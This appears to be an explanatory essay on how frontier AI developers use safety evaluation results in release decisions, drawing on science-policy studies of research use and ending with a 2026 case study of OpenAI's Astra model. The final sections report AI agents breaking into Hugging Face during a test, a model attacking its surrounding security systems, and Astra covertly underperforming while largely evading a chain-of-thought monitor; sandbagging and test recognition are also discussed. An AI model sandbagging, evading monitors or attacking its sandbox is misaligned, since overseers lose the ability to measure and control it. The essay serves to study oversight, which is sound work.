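# How policymakers and developers use safety evaluation results in frontier AI release decisions

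## What safety evaluations are and who decides on a release

A safety evaluation is a structured test that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model to judge its risk. It may examine what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Most safety evaluations are of frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) test such models before release. Each has also published a safety framework, a policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions.

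The frameworks cover rare and very large harms. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists to meet Californian and European law, also covers smaller disasters, down to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. It adds manipulation and loss of control to the list.

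### Kinds of test

A capability test measures whether a model can do a specific task. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the "capture the flag" exercises that this British government body uses heavily to test frontier models. The testers give the model some software tools and a target computer system with a "flag" hidden inside. A program can score the exercise because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Testers want to know the most a model could do if misused, and refusals would hide that. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software it has.

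Tests of behaviour, or propensity tests, examine what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. A tester might give it an ordinary job inside a sealed software environment and watch whether it tries to get out, or whether it lies to the user to please them. OpenAI lists both as signs that a model does not reliably follow instructions. Testers cannot learn this from a high score on a hacking exercise, since a model may be able to break out of its environment but never try.

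Safeguard tests are attacks on the protections around a model. Anthropic blocks help with biological weapons using classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. It pays bounties to outsiders who find a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records such bounties between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The company then compared the outsiders' findings with those of its own automated attack system. Its goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders combined, and it said in October that it had met this goal.

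In expert red-teaming, experts in a field try to get a model to produce something harmful. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries before launching GPT-4o in 2024 and gave them several months with successive versions of the model. Red-teaming can be applied to different subjects, and the same expert may test both a model's knowledge and its safeguards.

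The remaining kind of evaluation, the uplift study, measures how much a model helps people do a task. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, gives the example of novices who work through a harmless imitation of the steps in a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Such trials test most directly whether a model would help someone cause harm, but differences between participants make the results noisy. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2024 RAND trial of attack planning in which the participants' own expertise made more difference than access to a language model.

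Some of these methods take much longer than others. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while full red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. Its pilot approach was to run the automated tests first and the longer studies only if the results were worrying.

### How to read a result

An evaluation score means little until someone compares it with a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have specified safeguards in place. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

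Nobody can test that directly, because doing so would be a crime. Developers instead measure proxies, such as whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. OpenAI sets in advance the scores on automated tests that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. Testers can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that they cannot rule it out.

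Showing that a model has reached a threshold can take more evidence than ruling the threshold out. Suppose experts believe that novices trying to make a pathogen mostly fail at the hands-on laboratory work. If a model cannot help with that work, the novices will still fail even if it helps with other steps, so testers can rule the threshold out. If it can help, testers have learned only that it removes one obstacle, and others may remain. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. OpenAI says more generally in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that a model's success on them does not show it has reached the threshold.

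Ruling out a capability is reliable only if testers have drawn out the model's best performance. Users may later find better prompts or attach better tools, and a model might deliberately underperform during testing (sandbagging). OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Evaluators report "cannot rule out" when results neither establish nor exclude a dangerous capability. The finding reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities. Anthropic had this problem with biology. When it revised its framework in February 2026, it explained that the available tests could neither exclude a high risk nor demonstrate one, as TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reported. How to treat such a model is a policy decision, and OpenAI has at times treated one as if it had crossed the threshold.

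The finding can change with more testing, as it did in 2026 for OpenAI's unreleased model Astra. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this was preliminary and that the company had not classified the model as Critical. The announcement reported a gap in the evidence, though a headline could easily have made it sound like a positive finding. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. In *Path to Astra* the company judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

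None of the three findings amounts to "safe". The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for outside tests to work as a certificate. There is also a step between any finding and a decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out the stages that established risk standards use, and gathering evidence about a risk belongs to a different stage from deciding whether the risk is acceptable. (The standards call the later stage "risk evaluation", which is confusing, since an AI safety evaluation belongs to the earlier one.)

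### Where the results appear

Inside OpenAI, staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The public mostly sees a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations, safeguards and remaining risks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects its system cards and addenda for smaller updates. Ziosi and colleagues describe adoption of such documents across the industry as uneven.

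A risk report is a developer's overall argument about the level of risk from its models, and it covers more than one release. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish one at intervals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, these reports go further than system cards because they include the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, in eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report uses evaluation results as support for claims. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

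A safety case is a stricter version of the same idea. It is a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those the aviation and nuclear power industries use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treated full safety cases as a goal, and conceded that making them as rigorous as an aircraft maker's would be hard.

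### What counts as a release decision

A release decision is a choice about who may use a model and on what terms. The narrowest release is to the developer's own staff. Even this can be risky, according to Anthropic, because a model in wide use inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge their safety. The wider stages of release are access for selected partners, then general sale, then publication of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights is a big enough change to call for a new assessment if the earlier reports no longer fit.

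OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Besides approving or rejecting the move, the company may delay the model, open it to a small group first, or add safeguards and go ahead. These are all release decisions, and a count of cancelled models would miss most of them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. With the original Astra, in August, it paused any work that did not meet tighter security rules, and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model before release.

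### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually explicit about who decides on a release. A Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards, then can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision.

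The people closest to the test results can therefore advise on a release but cannot block it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessments of AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the advisory group. The rules may already be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was on the way. In November, OpenAI described the roles more loosely, saying its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

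In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts four parties that can veto a big advance in capabilities at Anthropic: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an independent body whose members have no financial interest in the company. According to GovAI, the board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's reason for going ahead is partly that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

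Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the company's plan for responding when a model nears a dangerous level of capability.

Private testing groups examine models and report their findings. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include unreleased models, training data and researchers.

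Governments also have testers, whose powers differ. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI test models by agreement with the developers. Their formal role is to advise, and neither was set up with the power to forbid a release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that does not comply.

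Evaluation results can therefore inform both company and government decisions. A company decides whether and on what terms to release a particular model, while a government may make a decision about a single model or set a rule for all models. Rules take longer to make and draw on much besides test scores, so the influence of any one result is harder to trace.

Tracing how evaluation results affected a release decision is hard even for a single model. Outsiders usually see a launch and an accompanying system card, and both would look much the same whether the results shaped the decision or the company had already made up its mind. A delay for further testing is also ambiguous, since it may come from real doubt or from a wish to put off a choice. What would we expect to see if results informed these decisions, justified them, or postponed them?

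## How science-policy studies describe the use of research

Researchers have asked a similar question about governments since the 1970s. Governments pay for a great deal of social research on subjects such as schools, crime and health, and then make policy on the same subjects, but it is often unclear whether the research affected the policy. Carol Weiss, a Harvard sociologist who did much of the founding work on this problem, observed in *Evaluation for Decisions* that evaluators expect their data to inform decisions and are often disappointed.

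Weiss's 1979 paper "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization" describes seven kinds of research use. She thought people were looking for only one of them and overlooking the rest.

### Weiss's seven models

In the *knowledge-driven* model, basic research produces a finding, applied research tests it, developers turn it into a product, and people adopt the product. The model assumes that knowledge will be used because it exists, even if nobody asked for it. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss thought this rare in the social sciences because their findings are seldom authoritative enough to compel action and do not easily turn into technologies that others can copy. Officials also pay little attention to the findings until people agree that there is a problem and what the options are.

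In the *problem-solving* model, policymakers facing a decision know what they want to achieve but lack some information, so they find or commission a study. This is what most people mean by using evidence. Later writers call it instrumental use, in which someone applies a result directly to a decision that a different result could have changed. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, think the field has overemphasized this picture, in which one person starts with a question, searches for information, weighs it and applies it.

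According to Weiss, many conditions must hold at once for a study to affect a decision directly. The decision must be well defined, and people must have the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and someone must have worked out which information is needed. The research must then fit the available choices, give a clear and well-supported answer, and reach the decision-makers while they are still deciding. They must understand it, and it must not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called the hope that commissioned studies would work this way "wildly optimistic". Some did affect decisions directly, but those decisions were usually low-level and narrow.

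In the *interactive* model, policymakers hear from researchers as well as journalists, planners, interest groups and political aides. Each contributes what they know, and a view of the problem emerges from their discussions. This depends more on contact between researchers and officials than on a finished study. Weiss cited British cases in which politicians had to decide before the research was complete. She regarded the process as familiar, but in a talk recorded in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, she said that researchers often have access to officials in smaller countries, and even in Britain, but rarely in the United States.

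In the *political* model, people have already taken a position, for reasons of interest, ideology or intellect that research is unlikely to change, and they use whatever research supports it to argue their case. Weiss thought this acceptable as long as nobody distorts the findings and all sides have access to them. She reasoned that people with accurate evidence on their side may as well use it, and that research with ready-made supporters is more likely to affect the outcome. In her experience, elected politicians used research most often to support positions they already held.

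In the *tactical* model, Weiss wrote, agencies sometimes use research for purposes that do not depend on its findings. An agency under criticism can reply that it has commissioned a study, and do nothing until the study ends. It can also ally itself with famous researchers for their prestige, or fund so many academics that they defend it when Congress reviews its budget. These tactics require only outside pressure and money for research.

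Weiss thought most social research affects policy through *enlightenment*. Ideas from many studies spread among informed people over the years and gradually change what officials see as a problem and which responses seem sensible. This can happen even if nobody commissioned the research and the researchers don't share the officials' goals. Weiss warned that wrong ideas can spread in the same way as right ones, and that sensational findings can crowd out important work. Since research often complicates a subject, advocates of almost any policy can find some that supports them. Enlightenment also depends on people having time to read. Weiss found it much less common in Congress, where members read for only about ten minutes a day, than among civil servants.

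In the last model, research is *part of a society's intellectual life*. Researchers, funders and policymakers respond to the same intellectual fashions and influence one another. Public worry about a subject may lead funders to pay for research on it, and the research may then add to the worry. Because this influence surrounds all research and doesn't link one study to one decision, it makes little sense to ask how often it happens. The model can help explain why researchers studied one question and not another.

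### What officials said about their own use

Weiss concluded in 1977 that officials use research more for enlightenment, or orienting themselves to problems, than for reaching solutions. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* suggests that this use is still far more common than the direct use that people in education assume is normal.

Weiss, Michael Bucuvalas and Laurie Bauman interviewed 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies, asking whether and how they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions. Weiss's 1980 article *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* reported that 11% said they never did, 22% said they did not do so consciously, and 10% said they used research but could not describe how. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7%, about 11 people, gave specific uses. One federal official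 said that data showing outpatient services could serve most alcoholics had affected the balance between outpatient and inpatient care.

The 7% figure partly reflects the question officials were asked, because many objected that they did not make decisions. They advised, drafted, budgeted and argued, but other offices had to sign off, and policy took shape without anyone choosing it at an identifiable moment. Weiss called this "decision accretion". It is hard to tell which study affected a decision if nobody can say when the decision was made.

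Officials said they looked for research when they were entering a new field, making a large commitment, or advising others on a subject they did not know well. Fifteen percent mentioned looking for research to support their arguments, and one said they cared about references only when preparing testimony for Congress. Another official described reading to clarify their own thinking before taking a position, then looking for every article that supported it.

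Weiss found the officials' detailed descriptions credible, but had been suspicious at first because their answers were so positive and officials might exaggerate how well informed they are.

### Which findings people say they would use

In another part of the project, Weiss and Bucuvalas tried to find out what makes research usable. They summarized each of 50 studies funded by the National Institute of Mental Health in a two-page abstract. Officials, managers of mental health facilities and researchers rated the studies on their methods, their fit with current policy and the political mood, and how clearly they pointed to a next step. The raters also said how likely they would be to rely on each study if the issue came up.

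Weiss and Bucuvalas concluded that people put research through two tests. In a truth test, they judge whether the research is sound and whether it fits what they already know. In a utility test, they judge whether it helps them, either by giving practical direction or by challenging the way things are done. Weiss had expected people to prefer studies that agreed with their beliefs, but they were more likely to say they would use a study that challenged their agency's policy, since one that confirmed what everybody believed was not news. However, when a study challenged accepted ideas, people wanted time to rethink and consult before changing anything.

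These ratings measured what people said they would do, which may not reliably predict what they do when their own program is at stake. Still, the ratings are a reason not to assume that managers will ignore a test result just because it is unwelcome.

### Research as a signal

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March asked why organizations systematically gather more information than they use and still keep asking for more. This would be odd if the only purpose of information were to make better choices.

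Feldman and March wrote that people in organizations "ask for reports and do not read them". Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a blog essay on their paper, goes through their explanations for this. The people who collect information are often not the people who need it, so they aim for quantity. Managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they try to cover every outcome in advance. People also distort information to win arguments, and their rivals gather more to answer them. The subtlest explanation is that gathering information is a sign of competence. Where people admire rational choice, collecting a lot of information makes a decision look careful even if nobody has read it.

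An outsider can learn little from the length of a system card alone, because a long one would fit this account but could also come from a company whose managers read every page.

*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) divides symbolic use into two kinds. In legitimizing use, an organization tries to strengthen its general claim to authority or resources by showing that it draws on expertise, as an AI company would by advertising the size of its testing team. In substantiating use, it cites research to support a particular position, such as quoting a score to defend a particular launch.

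Boswell also predicted when each kind of use would occur. An organization judged by its results has a reason to use knowledge instrumentally, because better knowledge should improve those results. An organization judged by what it says and decides has more reason to use knowledge to look legitimate. Substantiating use is likely in policy disputes where the parties accept that evidence, rather than votes or values, should settle the question.

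Boswell studied the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002. Its official purpose was to supply research that would improve EU policy on immigration and asylum, but some of its studies came too late. One on reception systems for asylum seekers appeared in May 2006, when the relevant directive was already in force. Few Commission staff outside the team that coordinated the network knew of its studies, yet the Commission worked hard to publicize the network. Boswell concluded that it had mainly given the Commission legitimacy, and that senior officials later saw it could also support their policy preferences. The staff who ran it continued to describe it as a contribution to policy.

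Boswell relied on nine interviews, ten questionnaires, documents and observation of three meetings. She also chose a case where she expected to find symbolic use. The study is good evidence that such use occurs, but it cannot show how often. It also suggests that testers and executives in the same company might sincerely disagree about what the tests are for.

### D.A.R.E. and imposed use

Weiss later studied Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), a program on which the evidence was unusually consistent. In D.A.R.E., a uniformed police officer visits an elementary school class for an hour a week to teach children how to refuse drugs. Between 60% and 80% of US school districts offered it at the time. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, more than 30 evaluations have found negligible long-term effects on teenage drug use. *Just Say No to D.A.R.E* (Rosenbaum, 2007) recommended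 that schools end the program or greatly reduce it.

Weiss studied why so many districts kept using D.A.R.E. Her team chose four states that had each run a statewide randomized evaluation of the program, took four districts in each state, and interviewed the people who selected drug programs. In an interview published by the Center for Justice Innovation, *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita* (2008), she explained that these people were paying attention to the evaluations, contrary to what she had suspected, and that a number of districts had dropped the program. Others kept it because they valued the relationships with police officers. Some of these districts had never expected a weekly class to change how teenagers behaved five years later, so the evaluations did not count against what they liked about the program.

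Many of the districts cut back or left about eight years after the first evaluations. By then teenage drug abuse no longer seemed the crisis it had been in the early 1980s, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the evidence.

The evaluations also affected schools in a way that the seven models did not cover. The US Department of Education required districts to choose only drug prevention programs with "scientific" support. Weiss, Erin Murphy-Graham and Sarah Birkeland introduced the term "imposed use" for this in 2005. Linnell's *Defining evidence use* describes it as use that a higher-level authority mandates. People can comply with such a rule without finding the evidence convincing or even reading it.

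In *The Fairy Godmother—and Her Warts*, Weiss, Murphy‐Graham and colleagues (2008) compared the federal rule to the fairy godmother evaluators sometimes wish for, who would make decision-makers pay attention to evaluations. Support for D.A.R.E. did fall, but the evidence for some of the programs that qualified was limited or questionable, and the federal procedure for identifying successful programs appeared biased. The rule also discounted local teachers' judgment. Weiss and her colleagues still thought it worthwhile to give evaluation more weight. A less hopeful article on Danish employment policy, *Why may evidence-based policies fail to improve policy performance* (Evidence & Policy, 2025), notes that evidence-based policies often fall short in practice.

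Imposed use therefore shifts the difficulty to the earlier step of choosing the test. When a rule requires decision-makers to consider a test's results, much depends on who chose the test and how good it is.

### How to tell the uses apart

An outsider who wants to know how a company used a test result can look for three signs.

One consideration is whether the company set its rule before it saw the result. A company that writes down in advance which safeguards a certain score requires has less room to decide afterwards what the score means. If it sets the rule after seeing the score, it can pick one that permits what it already wanted to do. Even a rule written in advance is not conclusive, because the company may have had a good idea of the score from earlier versions of the model, and it may be able to change the rule later.

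A result that arrives after a decision cannot have informed it, as with the Commission's study of asylum reception. A result that arrives before a company announces a launch is only weak evidence that the company used it, because the company may have privately decided to launch long before it finished testing.

A launch after good evaluation results looks the same whether the results decided the matter or the company had already made up its mind. The two explanations lead to different expectations only when the results are bad. A single case in which a company delays, restricts or cancels a release after an adverse result is therefore stronger evidence that evaluations influence decisions than many launches after good results. It is still not proof, since the company might have wanted to delay for some other reason.

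All of this is indirect evidence for what we really want to know, which is whether another result would have changed the choice. It is easy to confuse this with whether the company would have chosen differently without any test. Weiss noted that many observers count research as used only if the decision would have been different in its absence, and that this makes use in policymaking look even rarer. It is too strict a standard for safety tests. Imagine a company that would have launched without testing, but would have stopped if the test had gone badly. The test goes well and it launches. The test changed nothing, but the company was using it instrumentally, in the same way that a driver uses a brake check that finds no fault. (By the same reasoning, a test is worth its cost to a decision only if some possible result would change that decision.)

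Nobody can observe what a company would have done if its evaluation results had been different. Minutes, early drafts and advance statements about what would stop a launch can help show whether the results affected the decision, as can comparisons between similar models that received different results. Boswell adds that an organization has no obvious reason to publicize research that it uses instrumentally. But publicity is a weak sign of how AI developers use evaluations, because they routinely publish system cards.

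These signs work best for single decisions. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* quotes Weiss's view that some contributions of research may "not be visible to the naked eye". A test result that slowly changes how people think may leave no trace in the records of any one release.

### An example: 60% on a hacking test

Suppose a company's year-old safety framework says that any model that passes at least 50% of a hacking test needs extra safeguards before it goes on sale. The company now has a model ready to launch in two weeks, but the safeguards would take two months. The model passes 60%. The table shows what the company might do under each kind of use, and what it would have done if the model had passed only 40%.

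| Use | At 60%, the company... | At 40%, it would have... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | delays the launch and adds the safeguards | launched on time |
| Political (substantiating) | launches on time and argues that the test exaggerates the real danger | launched on time and quoted the score as evidence of safety |
| Legitimizing | launches on time and publicizes how much testing it does | done the same |
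| Tactical | launches on time and tells a worried regulator to wait for a longer study | done the same |
| Enlightenment | launches on time, but its staff start to take hacking more seriously and write stricter rules for later models | launched on time and kept its old rules |
| Imposed | delays and adds the safeguards because a law requires it | launched on time, as the law allowed |

At a score of 40%, the company launches on time in every row. The uses lead to different decisions only when the score is bad, and even then some look alike. Imposed and instrumental use lead to the same delay, and we could tell them apart only by knowing what the company would do without the law. Enlightenment cannot be distinguished from indifference until the next model.

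Weiss's other models fit the example less well. In the knowledge-driven model, the company might notice that an AI model this good at hacking could also find flaws for defenders, and build a security product nobody had asked for. In the interactive model, its security staff, outside testers and government contacts might talk for several weeks and settle on a release to selected partners, treating the 60% as one consideration among many. The model of intellectual life bears on why the company was testing for hacking rather than something else in the first place.

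The company might also reply that 60% is not clearly above the 50% threshold. If the test has 50 tasks, the model passed 30. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Running more tasks would be reasonable. But a score of 40% would have the same margin of error, and its range of 26% to 54% also includes the threshold. If the company would have accepted 40% without a second test, it is questioning only the results it dislikes.

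Political use in this example could still meet Weiss's conditions if the company published the score and the threshold, let critics examine the test, and argued openly that the threshold is too low. It would not meet them if the company reported only that the model could not complete the hardest tasks. Conversely, the delay in the table's first row may not have been a response to the evaluation. If the company lacked the computing power for a launch, it might have delayed anyway and cited safety because that sounded better.

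### Where the fit is imperfect

Weiss studied government officials who read social research done mostly by other people. AI developers often test their own products, and the same company may write the threshold, choose the test, run it, interpret the score and decide on the release. In some ways this makes instrumental use easier, because the testers know which decision is coming and who will make it, and can design the test for that decision. Weiss's officials rarely had research that suited their choices so closely.

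However, the company has a financial interest in the outcome and can influence the evidence before anyone outside sees it. This also makes political use harder to defend. Weiss's conditions for it were accurate reporting and access for all sides, but critics of a release often cannot run the tests on an unreleased model or see the results the company left out.

A release is also a clearer event than most of the policies Weiss studied. It has a date, and at a company like OpenAI someone has to approve it, which should make a test's influence easier to trace. But release decisions can still build up gradually. A company trains a model, lets its staff use it, promises it to partners and books the launch, and each step makes the release harder to stop. A test just before general release may come after most of the real choices have been made.

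An AI developer does not clearly belong to any one of Boswell's types. Customers judge it by how well its products work, which should lead it to use capability results instrumentally. But the disasters that safety tests address are rare, and a company that prevents one has no visible result to point to. Regulators and the public mostly have to judge its safety work by what it says and decides, and Boswell would expect legitimizing use in those circumstances. The same company might therefore use its capability results and its safety results differently.

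D.A.R.E. is the closest of these cases to AI testing, because the evaluators were measuring a particular program that districts could keep or drop. D.A.R.E. was still running when opinion turned against it eight years after the first evaluations, but AI companies now replace their leading models within months. If they take years to understand what a test result means, the tested model will be long out of use, and only later models can benefit.

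## The view that test results decide releases

In the hacking test example, a company that used the results instrumentally delayed the launch and added the safeguards. Developers with safety frameworks say they do much the same. They say they decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test each model for them, and add protections or hold the model back if the tests find them.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model gains a certain ability. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure consumers could not easily get that help from it.

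People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. Someone who thinks it is decades away gives up little by signing, since most of the burden comes only if the ability appears. A developer that makes the promise early also doesn't yet know which product it will affect, so it has less reason to write a convenient rule.

Weiss thought that studies seldom affect decisions directly because so many conditions must hold at once. A safety framework is designed to meet most of those conditions. It identifies the decision and the people who make it, states what they need to know, and schedules the tests to finish before the launch. But it can't ensure that the findings don't conflict with strong interests, because a bad result nearly always conflicts with a company's interest in launching. A public promise is supposed to offset this by making the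 result embarrassing to ignore.

### From a score to a requirement

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three abilities that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks.

| Ability | High: the model... | Critical: the model... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
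| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
| AI research | helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

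When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it from theft during development. If the model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale.

At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It had not worked out what these would be when it wrote the framework in April 2025. It committed to "halt further development" until it had specified them, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

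If a model scores above the preset levels on the automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it has crossed the threshold, or first ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. For a model over the threshold, OpenAI lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how effective they must be. The group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

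A bad result under this system usually leads to more protection and would rarely lead to cancellation. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Developers can also loosen their rules. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Its 2025 framework dropped that limit. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

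In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause the training of models whose abilities had outgrown its control of them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. This may well be true, but it means that the promise was weakest when keeping it would have hurt Anthropic the most.

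### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI had never classified a model as Critical before it tested Astra. After a few days of evaluations, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. The company also began to monitor Astra whenever it worked as an agent, taking actions as well as answering questions. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alert security staff to anything dangerous.

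It is hard to say how much the test contributed to the slowdown. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation, and OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its newest models. It gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and reported the company's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". By September, however, OpenAI was saying it had paused for two weeks after the break-in to harden its training systems.

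At least one change clearly came from the test. OpenAI already required monitoring of training and evaluation runs that used tools, for every model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. After the finding of 7 August, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, which it had not done for Sol. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

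OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the model's behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The preliminary finding in August had already delayed training, but the final classification caused no further delay because OpenAI announced it together with its judgment that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

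The evidence for the classification was strong, but some of it pointed the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts asked the model to break into a widely used web browser. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours.

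Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. In its hardest category of challenges, which use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. OpenAI could have used this result to justify classifying the model as only High. It chose the more restrictive classification, which is some evidence that it wasn't just looking for results that suited it.

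OpenAI justified the release mostly with tests of safeguards and behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to selected users, as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's approval both drew on an internal report on these safeguards.

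OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and UK AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. In one OpenAI test, researchers told each model to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time, but Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

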